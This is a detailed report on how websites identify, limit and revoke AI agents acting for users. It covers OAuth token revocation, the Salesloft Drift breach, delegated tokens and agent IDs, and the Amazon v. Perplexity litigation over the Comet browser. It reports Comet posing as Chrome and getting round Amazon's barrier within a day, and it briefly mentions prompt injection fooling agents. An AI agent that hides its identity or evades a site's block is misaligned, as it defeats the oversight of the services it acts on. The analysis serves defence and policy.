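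The numbers are made up, but tests by Wang and colleagues showed the same pattern. Cloudflare's free controls kept out only Manus, which identifies itself. Cloudflare's new default puts declared agents at a further disadvantage, because a signed agent is easy to block on pages with ads. Cloudflare also tries to block undeclared agents on those pages, but it has to recognise them first.

Account penalties do little to change whether an operator declares its agent, because they fall on the customer. If a customer values her account at 100 points, and the shop has a 10% chance of catching the agent and closes her account whenever it does, she loses an average of 10 points per undeclared task. She might well prefer an agent that declares itself, but she may not know whether hers does.

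Cloudflare can withdraw verified status from a large operator it catches evading sites' wishes, which would hurt the operator on every site that relies on Cloudflare's list. A website's owner can also sue the operator, as Amazon sued Perplexity over its Comet browser. An open-source agent running on somebody's laptop has no verified status to lose and may have no company behind it to sue.

The shop can change the payoffs itself by letting declared agents onto most pages and asking the customer to confirm any purchase. If the extra step lowers CloudHelper's payoff by one point, a declared task is worth 9 and hiding is worth 8.5. The shop would lose some advertising income on those visits, which is a small loss for a shop that earns its money from sales and a much larger one for Amazon.

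## How can an agent be cut off without locking out its user?

A shop that lets in declared agents needs a way to stop one that goes wrong. If ParcelHelper starts cancelling orders without being asked, the shop can withdraw ParcelHelper's access and customer 70418 can keep shopping. How quickly the cancellations stop depends on how the shop checks ParcelHelper's token.

### Revoking a token

When the customer approved ParcelHelper, the shop stored a grant, its record of what she allowed the application to do. Under that grant, ParcelHelper can get a refresh token as well as its hour-long access token. The refresh token lasts much longer, and ParcelHelper uses it only to get a new access token when the old one expires, so the customer doesn't have to approve the application every hour.

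*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a web address where an application can ask a service to revoke a token it no longer needs. A service that follows this standard must be able to revoke refresh tokens and should be able to revoke access tokens. When it revokes a refresh token, it should also cancel the access tokens from the same grant, if it can. When it revokes an access token, it may leave the refresh token working, so a shop that revokes only the access token ending 9f3c might see ParcelHelper return seconds later with a new one. To cut the application off, the shop has to revoke the refresh token or the whole grant.

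Under the standard, revocation is supposed to take effect at once, but it may reach some of a service's servers later than others. If the shop's server answers a revocation request with code 503 (temporarily unavailable), ParcelHelper must assume the token still works and may try again later.

### Self-contained tokens and tokens checked at each use

A self-contained token lists the customer, the application, the scopes and the expiry time, usually with the issuer's signature. Any of the shop's servers can check it without contacting the server that issued it. This saves time, but a server that checks tokens this way will accept a revoked one until it expires.

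The alternative is a token that is only a reference, such as a random string, and means nothing until a server looks it up. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) standardised the lookup. The server that received the request sends the token to the server that issued it, which replies with "active" set to true or false. For a valid token, the reply can also include the customer, the application and the scopes. For a revoked token, it should contain only the "false" result, so that the caller learns as little as possible.

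Lookups at every request slow the service down, so a server may keep the answer for a while and reuse it. Richer warns that a revoked token can still work during that time.

### 350 actions or 950

The difference is easiest to see in numbers. Suppose the faulty agent takes *r* actions a minute, the shop needs *D* minutes to notice and *V* minutes to revoke the grant, and the access token keeps working for another *L* minutes. The agent then takes

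*r* × (*D* + *V* + *L*)

actions before it stops. At 10 actions a minute, with 30 minutes to notice and 5 to revoke, a token that the shop checks at each use allows 10 × 35 = 350 actions. A self-contained token with another 60 minutes to run allows 10 × 95 = 950.

The 950 is a worst case, in which ParcelHelper collected a new token just before the shop revoked the grant. If the shop revokes the grant at a random point in the token's hour, the token has 30 minutes left on average and the total is 650.

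| How the shop checks tokens | Longest use after revocation | Most actions in total | Lookups or renewals per agent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up every request | None | 350 | 600 |
| Looks up and reuses the answer for 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 400 | 12 |
| Self-contained token, 5-minute lifetime | 5 minutes | 400 | 12 |
| Self-contained token, 60-minute lifetime | 60 minutes | 950 | 1 |

With 10,000 agents each making a request every six seconds, looking up every request means about 1,670 lookups a second. Reusing each answer for five minutes cuts that to about 33, but an agent that goes wrong can take up to 50 more actions after its access is revoked. Lodderstedt and colleagues mention short-lived tokens as a compromise for the same reason. The five-minute window is probably tolerable for cancellations, but a bank moving money might prefer to look up every request.

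A shop whose self-contained tokens last an hour can also block ParcelHelper straight away if each token contains its client identifier. Every server keeps a short list of blocked applications and refuses their tokens. The shop has to build its own way of sharing that list between servers, since Lodderstedt and colleagues note that no standard covered this kind of communication, at least in 2013.

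In the 350 case, though, 300 of the actions happen before the shop notices anything. Halving the detection time would prevent 150 actions, three times as many as happen during the five-minute window. A lower rate limit on cancellations also helps, because it applies before anyone notices a problem. At one cancellation a minute, the totals fall from 350 and 950 to 35 and 95.

*Provable Authority*, a proposal from October 2026, goes further by checking an agent's authority again each time somebody relies on it. Before each action, the system confirms that the agent's status is current and reserves room under a per-transaction limit and a total limit. It then issues a credential that works once. If the customer had set a total of 20 cancellations, a faulty agent could make no more than 20, even if the shop never noticed. The system adds a check before every action, and somebody has to choose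 limits that don't get in the way of ordinary work.

### Who can withdraw access

The customer, the shop and the operator can each cut the agent off, but they have different controls and know different things.

Customer 70418 can revoke the grant if the shop has a page listing her connected applications. She could also press "disconnect" inside ParcelHelper, but that works only if ParcelHelper notifies the shop. If it merely deletes her profile, the grant and any copy of the token remain valid. Lodderstedt and colleagues wanted an application to have its tokens revoked when a user logs out or uninstalls it, so that no grant stays in force without her knowledge.

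The shop can revoke one customer's grant to ParcelHelper or every customer's at once. The shop is the first to see a pattern across customers, but it doesn't know what each of them asked for. A hundred cancellations in an hour might come from a fault or from a news report about dangerous lamps.

The operator can stop the agent's run, and is usually the only party that can stop the agent on every service. But the shop has to trust the operator's claim that the run has stopped. When someone runs an open-source agent on their own laptop, the shop has no separate operator to contact.

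A company's security team may also want to act from outside the service. Parecki (2026), in *Global Token Revocation*, proposes a way for a security tool or a company's login system to ask a service to revoke all of a user's tokens and make her log in again. (The February 2026 draft was due to expire on 29 August.) This suits a stolen account but works poorly for one misbehaving agent, because it also disconnects all the user's other applications.

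### Ending a browser session

If the shop ends session s-71be to stop an agent in the customer's own browser, the customer has to log in again, and the agent can then use her new session cookie. Ending the session therefore only pauses the agent. The customer can stop it by closing or removing the agent's extension, but the shop can't do that for her.

The cloud browser is easier to cut off, because it has its own session, s-c204, which the shop can end. If the shop shows the customer a list of logged-in devices, she can end the session herself, provided she recognises "Chrome on macOS, data centre" as her agent. But the cloud browser can get back in if it has saved her password, or if she logs in through it again.

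Whether the shop can cut off an agent without logging out the customer depends more on where the agent's login came from than on where its browser runs. If the customer has imported her Chrome cookies into the browser in Anthropic's desktop app, and the shop treats both browsers as one session, ending that session logs her out of both.

People who are worried about an agent often change their password. This stops anyone from logging in with the old one, but its effect on existing access varies. Some services end every session except the one in which the customer changed the password. That stops the cloud agent but not a local agent, which uses the remaining session. ParcelHelper never had the password, so its token keeps working unless the shop also revokes tokens. The same is true of an API key that the customer pasted into an agent.

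| Measure | Application with its own token | Agent in her own browser | Cloud browser agent | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke the application's grant | Stops, at the latest when its access token expires | Continues | Continues | Stays logged in |
| End the home session | Continues | Stops until she logs in again | Continues | Has to log in again |
| End the cloud session | Continues | Continues | Stops until someone logs in there again | Stays logged in |
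| Change the password at home, ending other sessions | Continues unless the shop also revokes tokens | Continues | Stops until someone logs in there again | Stays logged in at home |

A shop could make the last measure more useful by asking customers who change their password whether to disconnect applications too. Many would say yes without realising that this also cuts off tools they want to keep, so it would be better to list the applications by name.

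### The Drift tokens, August 2025

After a data theft in August 2025, one application's access was ended for all its customers. The sales software company Salesloft runs Drift, an AI chat agent for companies' websites. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, which holds their sales records, so Drift had tokens for their Salesforce accounts. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, a group that Google tracks as UNC6395 used stolen Drift tokens to copy large amounts of data from Salesforce customers. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

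The cause was stolen credentials, not anything the chat agent did, but the remedy would have been the same for a faulty agent. Salesloft announced on 20 August that it had revoked the connections between Drift and Salesforce (The Hacker News, 2025). According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, Salesloft also revoked all active access and refresh tokens for Drift. The thieves had stolen refresh tokens too, and could have used them to get new access tokens for as long as the refresh tokens stayed valid.

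Revoking Drift's tokens stopped its integration with Salesforce for every customer, even companies whose data nobody had touched. Revoked tokens can't be reused, so customers would have had to authorise Drift again to restore the integration. But employees' own Salesforce logins didn't depend on those tokens. A thief using employees' browser sessions would have been harder to remove, because ending those sessions would also have logged the employees out.

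Drift's tokens were separate for each customer, so in principle Salesloft could have revoked only the stolen ones, but it would have had to know which those were. When one company stores every customer's tokens, a break-in there means any of them might have been stolen, and leaving some active would be hard to justify.

The timing was also much worse than in the lamp example. According to Google, the thefts from Salesforce began as early as 8 August and continued until at least 18 August. Drift's tokens were revoked on 20 August, which may have been too late to prevent any of the known thefts, though it did block further ones. The thieves also searched the data for passwords and for keys to other systems, such as Amazon's cloud. Revoking Drift's tokens did not disable these, and Google advised companies to replace them.

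Cutting Drift off from Salesforce also left its other connections in place. In its first advisory, Salesloft said the incident didn't affect customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce. But on 28 August, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thieves had also compromised tokens for the Drift Email integration. They told customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Salesloft then took Drift offline. The Hacker News (2025) later reported that this would remove the chat agent from customers' websites.

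In a similar case that November, Salesforce itself revoked all active tokens for applications published by another software company, Gainsight, and temporarily removed the applications from its app marketplace, according to BeyondMachines' *Salesforce revokes Gainsight application tokens after data theft campaign targeting customer Instances*. A service can do this without waiting for the operator, but it too has to choose between protecting customers who have lost data and keeping the tool working for customers who need it.

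### Tokens that name both the customer and the agent

Revoking all of an application's tokens is a blunt response if only one of the operator's agents is at fault. A delegated credential names both the user and the agent acting for her, so the service can respond more narrowly.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes how a program can trade one token for another, resulting in either impersonation or delegation. With impersonation, the new token identifies only the user, so a service that receives it can't tell the agent from the user. With delegation, the token identifies the user as its subject and the agent in a field called `act`, short for actor.

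*Illustrative entry: a delegated token for the lamp order, decoded*

```
issuer     login.example
audience   shop.example
subject    70418
scopes     read orders, cancel orders
expires    15:00
act        cloudhelper-assistant
```

An ordinary OAuth token identifies the application, but the `act` field can be more specific. For example, it can distinguish a company's sales agent from its support agent when both run behind one gateway. The shop could then refuse `cloudhelper-assistant` for all customers, or only for customer 70418, while still accepting her other agents. The precision depends on the issuer, which might use one name for a whole product or a different name for each agent.

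The standard also defines a field called `may_act`, which names a party allowed to act for the customer. The server that issues tokens can check this field before approving an exchange, which would prevent CloudHelper from naming any agent it likes.

Blocking an agent is harder when it can hand work to another. Suppose CloudHelper's assistant passes the cancellation to a returns agent. The new token can list the returns agent as the current actor, with the assistant nested inside that entry as an earlier actor. But under the standard, a service must decide on access using only the token's main fields and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as background information. So a shop that had blocked the assistant would have no standard basis for refusing the returns agent. The server that issues the tokens has to enforce the block instead, by refusing to issue the new token.

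Revoking a token doesn't automatically revoke the tokens it was exchanged for either. Jones and colleagues describe an exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. A service may pass a revocation on, but the standard doesn't require it. In their first worked example, the new token lasts 60 seconds, so it can outlast a revocation by at most a minute. A new token that lasted an hour would bring back the 950 problem.

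Two later drafts try to fill gaps in the standard. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) argues that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent delegation relationships or classify the actor. Without that, a service can't be sure whether the name in `act` belongs to a person, an agent or an ordinary program. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six ways to carry a chain of agents from one token to the next, which differ in how much of the chain they disclose. A shop investigating a wrong cancellation would want the whole chain, but an operator may not want to reveal every supplier it uses.

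### A delegation that the customer signs

In all these cases, a server decides what goes into the token. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose that the customer sign the delegation herself. Their scheme uses three tokens and a login provider, a company such as Google that confirms people's identities to other sites.

The customer logs in with the provider and gets the ordinary token that identifies her. She then registers her agent there, and it gets its own identity token. The agent's vendor could handle this registration in the background when she creates the agent. Finally, she issues a delegation token that refers to the other two, for example by containing a hash of each. It can state what the agent may do, when the permission expires, where to check whether she has revoked it, and where a service can send a record of the agent's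 actions.

The shop checks that both identity tokens are genuine, that the delegation token refers to them and is signed by the customer, and that the action is within the delegation token's limits. If the customer revokes the delegation, her own identity token still works, and so does any other agent she has registered.

A customer could also narrow her agent's authority instead of ending it, for example by letting it read orders but no longer cancel them. South and colleagues argue that such limits should name particular resources in a form that ordinary software can enforce. A language model could draft the rules from her plain-language instruction, and she would approve them. South and colleagues don't trust the instruction alone, since an ambiguous phrase or a prompt injection could widen the agent's access. Customers may also approve a faulty draft without reading it closely.

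The scheme has drawbacks that South and colleagues acknowledge. An agent may need to sign in separately to each service, much as a new email program does for each account. It could instead present the delegation token directly, but the shop would then be less sure that the token is fresh, which it needs to know after a revocation. The login provider could also see which services each agent visits. To limit this, South and colleagues suggest giving each service a different pseudonym for the same user, or using credentials that the holder can show without a central provider. The second option protects privacy better but needs extra work to support revocation.

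It would also be a lot of work for a small shop, which would have to accept outside tokens, check whether they had been revoked and record the results before it got any benefit.

### IDs for one run of an agent

None of this stops an agent that one service has cut off from causing trouble at another. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, roughly one chat session with one user. The ID could combine the system's name with a name for the session, and link to safety documents, past incidents and the IDs of any other agents the session started.

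*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes an agent that recommends things to its user across many services and begins to malfunction, perhaps spamming forums and overloading search engines. Each service can revoke the agent's API token, but that doesn't stop the agent from using new services, and the tokens don't reveal that the same agent is behind all the complaints. With a shared ID, each service could report the same session to the operator. The operator could then investigate the session, shut it down and notify the user. The paper compares shared IDs to process IDs, the numbers that let an operating system restrict one running program without stopping the rest.

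How well blocking one session works depends on what went wrong. If a malicious page planted instructions in the session, a new session may not contain them, so blocking the old ID is about right. If the model misreads cancellation pages, it will make the same mistake in the next session under a new ID. The shop would then have to block the part of the ID that identifies the system, which would turn away every customer who uses that system.

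The arrangement also needs operators to answer complaints, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that some may not. They leave open how people who run their own agents would get IDs, but suggest an automated service like Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites. Without such a service, a rule requiring IDs would push those people towards the large operators. A user could also escape an agent's history by copying its instructions into a new session.

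IDs would have to be hard to forge, or an attacker's agent could pose as someone else's and get that agent blocked. IDs could also be used to follow a customer's agent from site to site, like a tracking cookie. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend limited trials focused on agents that move money or contact people. Services could still let in agents without IDs but limit how often they make requests. That seems sensible for the lamp shop, where most requests only read product pages.

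### An account for the agent

Technically, the simplest solution is to give the agent its own account. Slack does this for agents that use bot tokens, so an administrator can remove a bot without affecting any employee's login.

If a shared bot posts something wrong, the service's record identifies the bot, but finding out which employee asked for the post may also require the operator's logs. Removing the bot takes it away from everyone, as the revocation did with Drift. A bot in a private channel might pass what it reads there to a colleague outside the channel unless the operator checks who is asking.

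Each way of identifying an agent needs something different from the service.

| Identity | What the service has to do | Narrowest cut it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Token with an `act` field | Trust the issuer, record the field, and apply limits and blocks to it | One agent for one customer |
| Delegation signed by the customer | Check three tokens and whether she has revoked the delegation | One delegation |
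| ID for each session | Check and store the ID, and report problems to the operator | One session |
| Account for the agent | Offer such accounts, set their permissions and record who is responsible | One account |

An agent account is the only one of the four that works on ordinary web pages without a new kind of token. The shop could let customer 70418 add a helper account that can see her orders and ask to cancel them, but can't change her address or use her saved card. Her agent would log in as the helper, in a separate browser profile so that the cookies don't mix. The shop could slow the helper down, end its session or close its account, and she would stay logged in. Some customers would still let the agent use their own login, because it allows more.

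## Can a service legally make agents identify themselves?

A helper account works only if customers and operators choose to use it. Amazon's terms instead require every agent in its store to identify itself. When Perplexity's Comet browser didn't, Amazon sued under laws against computer break-ins. On 4 August 2026, a federal appeals court concluded that Amazon would probably lose, because when a customer shops with Comet, the customer, not Perplexity, enters Amazon's computers. A service can still demand identification in its terms and try to block agents that refuse. But it probably can't use computer break-in laws against the maker of an agent built like Comet, at least in the western states this court covers.

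### From Buy with Pro to a lawsuit

The dispute started before Comet existed, over Buy with Pro, a feature Perplexity offered in November 2024. It placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed, some of which had Prime, Amazon's paid membership. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter he wrote as Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025) complained that this broke Prime's terms and risked making returns difficult. By his account, Perplexity agreed to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies had settled on terms.

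Perplexity released its Comet browser in July 2025. A customer logs in to Amazon in the browser on her own computer, and its assistant can then search, click and order for her. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, which quotes Amazon's complaint, Comet sent Amazon the same user-agent string as Google Chrome. On 4 August, Amazon told Perplexity's chief business officer, Dmitry Shevelenko, that agents had to be open about what they were. Amazon says he claimed that Comet wasn't "agentic". On 19 August, Amazon put up a technical barrier, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it.

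Amazon complained to Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, twice in September. In a letter of 31 October, Kaba demanded that Perplexity stop Comet from posing as Chrome and gave the company until 3 November to agree. Amazon sued in federal court in San Francisco on 4 November.

Amazon sued Perplexity under two statutes. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main federal law against hacking. It carries criminal penalties and also lets victims sue. The Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA) is its Californian counterpart. Amazon also accused Perplexity of breaking its terms of service, but breach of contract isn't among the claims that PPC Land lists. One likely reason is that Amazon's Conditions of Use bind its users, and Perplexity isn't a party to them. Perplexity's later appeal brief makes this point and says Amazon has acknowledged it, according to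 PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*.

To win under the CFAA, Amazon has to prove that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer, either without authorisation or beyond the authorisation it had, and obtained information from it. Amazon must also prove that it lost at least $5,000 within a year. The law firm Cooley lists these requirements in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*.

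### Amazon's case and Perplexity's reply

Amazon's central claim was that a customer can't let a third party into her account if Amazon has told that party to stay out. *Amazon sues Perplexity for alleged violations of Computer Fraud & Abuse Act* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2025) reproduces extracts from the complaint, in which Amazon compares Perplexity to an intruder whose "trespass involves code rather than a lockpick".

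Kaba gave several reasons for wanting agents to identify themselves. Security researchers had shown that planted instructions and phishing pages could fool Comet, and Amazon can't manage that risk if it can't tell which visits are Comet's. Comet might also pick a worse price or a slower delivery. For example, it didn't offer customers the option to add a product to a delivery already on its way. According to the complaint, Amazon's advertising business also bears the cost of filtering out ad views by agents before it bills advertisers.

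The security reason is the best of these. The complaint about deliveries is weaker, since a customer can reasonably decide for herself that saving time matters more than combining parcels.

Perplexity replied that Comet's assistant is the customer's helper. In a public statement quoted by CX Dive, Perplexity said Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor". Perplexity also said that login details stay on the customer's device and that Amazon's real concern was advertising. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*, Perplexity said AI agents "don't have eyeballs" to see Amazon's ads.

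Perplexity answered the charge of disguise by arguing in its brief that Comet's user-agent string is substantially the same as those of other Chromium-based browsers, such as Microsoft Edge. That is a fair defence of the browser, but Amazon was complaining about the assistant, whose clicks arrive with the same string as the customer's own. Amazon's engineers therefore had to work out Comet's fingerprint from network traffic, and Amazon counts their time among its losses in the complaint.

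### The injunction of March 2026

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is going on. It barred Comet's agent from the password-protected parts of the store. She found that Amazon would probably win because Amazon hadn't authorised Perplexity's access, even if its customers had. According to Courthouse News, Perplexity also argued that it would lose its head start in AI shopping tools, but she rejected this because people could still use Comet on other sites.

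She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision of the same appeals court, the Ninth Circuit. Power Ventures ran a site that gathered people's accounts on several social networks into one page. Its users had agreed to this, and some also let it send messages to their Facebook friends to promote the site. Facebook sent the company a letter telling it to stop and blocked it, but Power Ventures carried on. The court held that a platform can withdraw a third party's permission even if users have shared their logins, and that continuing to access the platform after such a letter is unauthorised access.

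Comet's case is similar because Perplexity also had its users' consent and also got round a block after Amazon objected. Kaba's letter quotes the 2016 court's warning that "technological gamesmanship" won't excuse liability once a platform has withdrawn permission. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) says no court had applied the rule to AI agents before.

The injunction had little practical effect. SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity's AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reported on 17 March that two Ninth Circuit judges had suspended it until the court could look at the case properly.

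### What the EFF and the ACLU told the appeals court

Two groups of outside organisations filed briefs supporting Perplexity in April. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wrote for a coalition that included Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) divides Comet into three parts: the browser on the customer's computer, the assistant inside it, and the AI systems on Perplexity's servers. Only the browser communicates with Amazon. The assistant reads the page the browser has already loaded, and Perplexity's servers receive information only from the customer's computer. The EFF argued that Perplexity therefore never enters Amazon's system, and that this alone was enough to reverse the injunction.

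The EFF also argued that most Amazon pages are public, so nobody needs permission to read them. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that a company could copy public LinkedIn profiles without breaking the CFAA, even after a letter telling it to stop. This argument is sound for product pages but not for order histories or checkouts, which require a login and were the subject of the injunction.

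*Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), written with the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that a service acting at a user's request and with her consent "stands in the user's shoes". The two groups were mainly worried about journalists and researchers, some of whose tools also work inside volunteers' logged-in accounts. For example, New York University's Ad Observatory gave people a browser extension for sharing the ads Facebook showed them, and Facebook's owner, Meta, threatened the project with legal action. If a letter is enough to make such work a crime, a platform can use one against any investigation it dislikes. The brief cites a survey of 167 researchers that found over 100 studies of X had been stalled, changed or cancelled. More than half of those interviewed mentioned fear of a lawsuit.

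The concern about letters is persuasive, but the argument that an agent stands in the user's shoes was hard for this court to accept, because Power Ventures' users had also consented and the company still lost. The EFF's point about who accesses Amazon let the judges rule for Perplexity without overturning that decision.

Amazon told the judges that Comet was "a textbook violation" of both laws (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). At the hearing on 11 June, one judge worried about "unintended consequences" of upholding the injunction (Riley, 2026, *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI*).

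### Who accessed Amazon?

The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The panel held that "whoever" means a person and that Comet's assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Under that reading, the assistant can't access a computer in the statutory sense, though someone using it can.

The panel then had to decide who had accessed Amazon, taking access to mean entering a computer system. When a customer asks Perplexity's assistant to find a product, it takes screenshots of the page in her browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for the next step. Her browser then contacts Amazon. Because Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's, the panel concluded that the customer had accessed Amazon with the assistant's help.

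Perplexity's liability depends on whether it or its customer was using the assistant. The distinction between tools and persons gets most of the attention but matters little here. Perplexity is a company, and companies count as "whoever", so it would be liable if it used a tool to break in somewhere.

The route of the traffic doesn't by itself settle who is accessing a site. If a thief remotely takes control of a customer's computer, every request also comes from her machine, but nobody would say that she had broken into the shop. Comet is different because the customer asked for the task. The panel took this into account, noting that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and needs direction from the user (quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026). But the assistant also needs instructions from Perplexity's servers, which determine each click. EFF explains that the panel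 didn't think this gave Perplexity enough control to count as the one accessing Amazon. Another court could reasonably disagree.

The panel also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. It wrote that Amazon's interpretation could "expose users themselves to criminal liability" for using an AI browser.

The claim under California law failed for the same reason, but the reasoning looks weaker here. The state law defines access more broadly, to include instructing a computer or causing input to it. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the panel's answer that the focus is still "on the person accessing or causing the access". Perplexity's instructions determine what the customer's browser sends to Amazon, so Amazon can at least argue that Perplexity causes the access.

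Amazon also had to show that it needed an injunction, and the panel found its evidence of harm weak. According to Cooley, the judges considered the worry about worse prices abstract and the cybersecurity concerns unconvincing. Amazon can still bring better evidence as the case continues.

### Power Ventures and BrandTotal

According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the panel gave two reasons why *Power Ventures* didn't decide the case. First, the 2016 court had focused on whether Power Ventures had permission and had assumed that the company itself accessed Facebook. Second, Power Ventures' own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine.

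The panel also discussed *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 decision by a federal trial court in California about a browser extension that collected data from Facebook users. The extension only copied what Facebook had already sent to the user's computer, so the judge found that it didn't access or communicate with Meta's servers.

| | Power Ventures | BrandTotal's extension | Comet's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
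| What it did | Combined people's accounts and sent messages through Facebook | Copied data already on the user's computer | Searched Amazon and placed orders |
| What contacted the platform | The company's own systems | The user's browser | The user's browser |
| Caused new actions on the platform | Yes | No | Yes |
| Result under the CFAA | Liable | No access by the extension | Probably no access by Perplexity |

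Like Power Ventures, Comet does things on the platform that wouldn't otherwise happen, but like BrandTotal, it sends its traffic through the user's browser. The panel acknowledged that the assistant was more active than BrandTotal's extension but treated the lack of direct contact between the two companies' servers as decisive.

This distinction is workable, but it makes little difference to the shop. If an agent cancels the wrong order, the damage is the same whether the request came from the customer's laptop or the operator's data centre.

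Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit on 18 August to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026). It described Comet as "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September, the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

### What the decision leaves open

The ruling decides only whether Amazon should have an injunction for now, and the case goes back to the trial court. The panel considered two statutes and one product, and wrote that it did "not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) therefore overstates the ruling when it concludes that retailers now face agent traffic "no statute lets them bar".

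Whether Perplexity had authorisation is still undecided. If later evidence shows that Perplexity does access Amazon, for example because its servers control more than the judges understood, *Power Ventures* would again be a serious problem for Perplexity. Amazon's letter and the August barrier would then be strong evidence that Perplexity had no permission.

The panel also didn't need to decide whether Amazon's losses count. Amazon claims well over $260,000, far above the $5,000 minimum, but some of that is the cost of investigating Comet. Kaba's letter cites *BrandTotal* because the judge there declined to rule out investigation costs as a loss. That part of the case could help Amazon, even though *BrandTotal* helped Perplexity on the question of access.

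Contract claims may be more useful to services. In a footnote, the panel said its decision doesn't stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms with users. LinkedIn lost to hiQ on the CFAA, but the trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban.

Amazon would find this harder with Comet because its contract is with the customer. It could close her account or sue her, but suing shoppers would be expensive and unpopular. It might have a better contract claim over Buy with Pro, where Perplexity held the accounts itself. Amazon could also try other claims against Perplexity, such as unfair competition or trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone else's property. The panel expressly left tort claims such as trespass undecided.

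In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what happens to customers if they are the ones accessing the site. A customer with a valid login is probably safe under the CFAA, because American courts have been reluctant to treat a breach of website rules as hacking. Goldman still sees a difficult choice. If every site could set binding conditions on how people visit, ordinary users might break the law without knowing it. But Amazon had made its wishes clear, and he asks why the law shouldn't support them.

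The decision doesn't require Amazon to let Comet in, so Amazon can put up another barrier. But if Perplexity gets around that one too, the CFAA probably won't help Amazon as long as Comet works the same way.

A cloud browser agent is in a different position because its requests go straight from the operator's computers to the service. Suppose the lamp shop tells CloudHelper to keep out both its browser extension and its cloud browser, and CloudHelper ignores the demand. The extension looks like Comet, and the customer is probably the one accessing the shop. The cloud browser looks more like Power Ventures, although the customer still gives the instructions.

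This gives operators an incentive to reduce their legal risk by moving from cloud browsers to extensions, which would make it harder for services to see who is visiting.

The law is also uncertain for agents that need less direction. If a customer told an agent once to keep her supplied with light bulbs, it might order them for years without asking. The agent would still be a tool, but it would be less natural to say that she had accessed the shop each time. Cooley expects that the result could also change if the AI company had more control. Goldman describes the point at which a software provider becomes legally responsible as "undefined and currently invisible".

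### Telling a person and telling a website

Perplexity refused to identify its agent, and no general law in the United States or the European Union appears to require an agent to identify itself to a website. Existing disclosure rules mostly protect people from mistaking a machine for a human.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, scheduled to apply from August 2026, requires providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. If CloudHelper's agent wrote to someone in the shop's customer service department, that person would be entitled to know. The rule doesn't apply when the agent clicks "Cancel order" on the website, because it isn't dealing with a person there.

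California's bot law, passed in 2018, forbids using a bot to mislead another person about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of a message and encourage a sale. The law's definition of "person" includes companies, so a shop could try to argue that an agent deceived it. But the law defines a "bot" as an account whose actions are all or nearly all automated, and an account that a customer also uses herself doesn't fit that definition well. An agent that buys a lamp for its user also isn't obviously deceiving the shop about the content of any message.

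Some laws go further for particular industries. The US Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016 makes it illegal to bypass the controls that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits, whether or not the software identifies itself. European payment law comes closest to what Amazon wants because it requires companies that access customers' bank accounts to identify themselves to the bank.

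## Who answers for a purchase an agent made?

The traces an agent leaves when it spends its user's money also affect who pays for its mistakes. Under the rules in force in November 2026, a customer whose agent buys the wrong thing will probably bear the cost unless the shop takes it back. A card dispute is between her bank and the shop, and the company that runs the agent often has no part in it.

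Suppose customer 70418 asks an agent for "a brass reading lamp for my desk, under $60". On 1 October 2026, the agent orders a brass floor lamp for $58 without showing her the order first. The shop sends it, and in November she asks her bank for the money back.

### From checkout to chargeback

The customer's bank, which gave her the card, is the issuer. The shop's bank or payment company is the acquirer. A card network such as Visa or Mastercard connects the two and writes the rules they follow.

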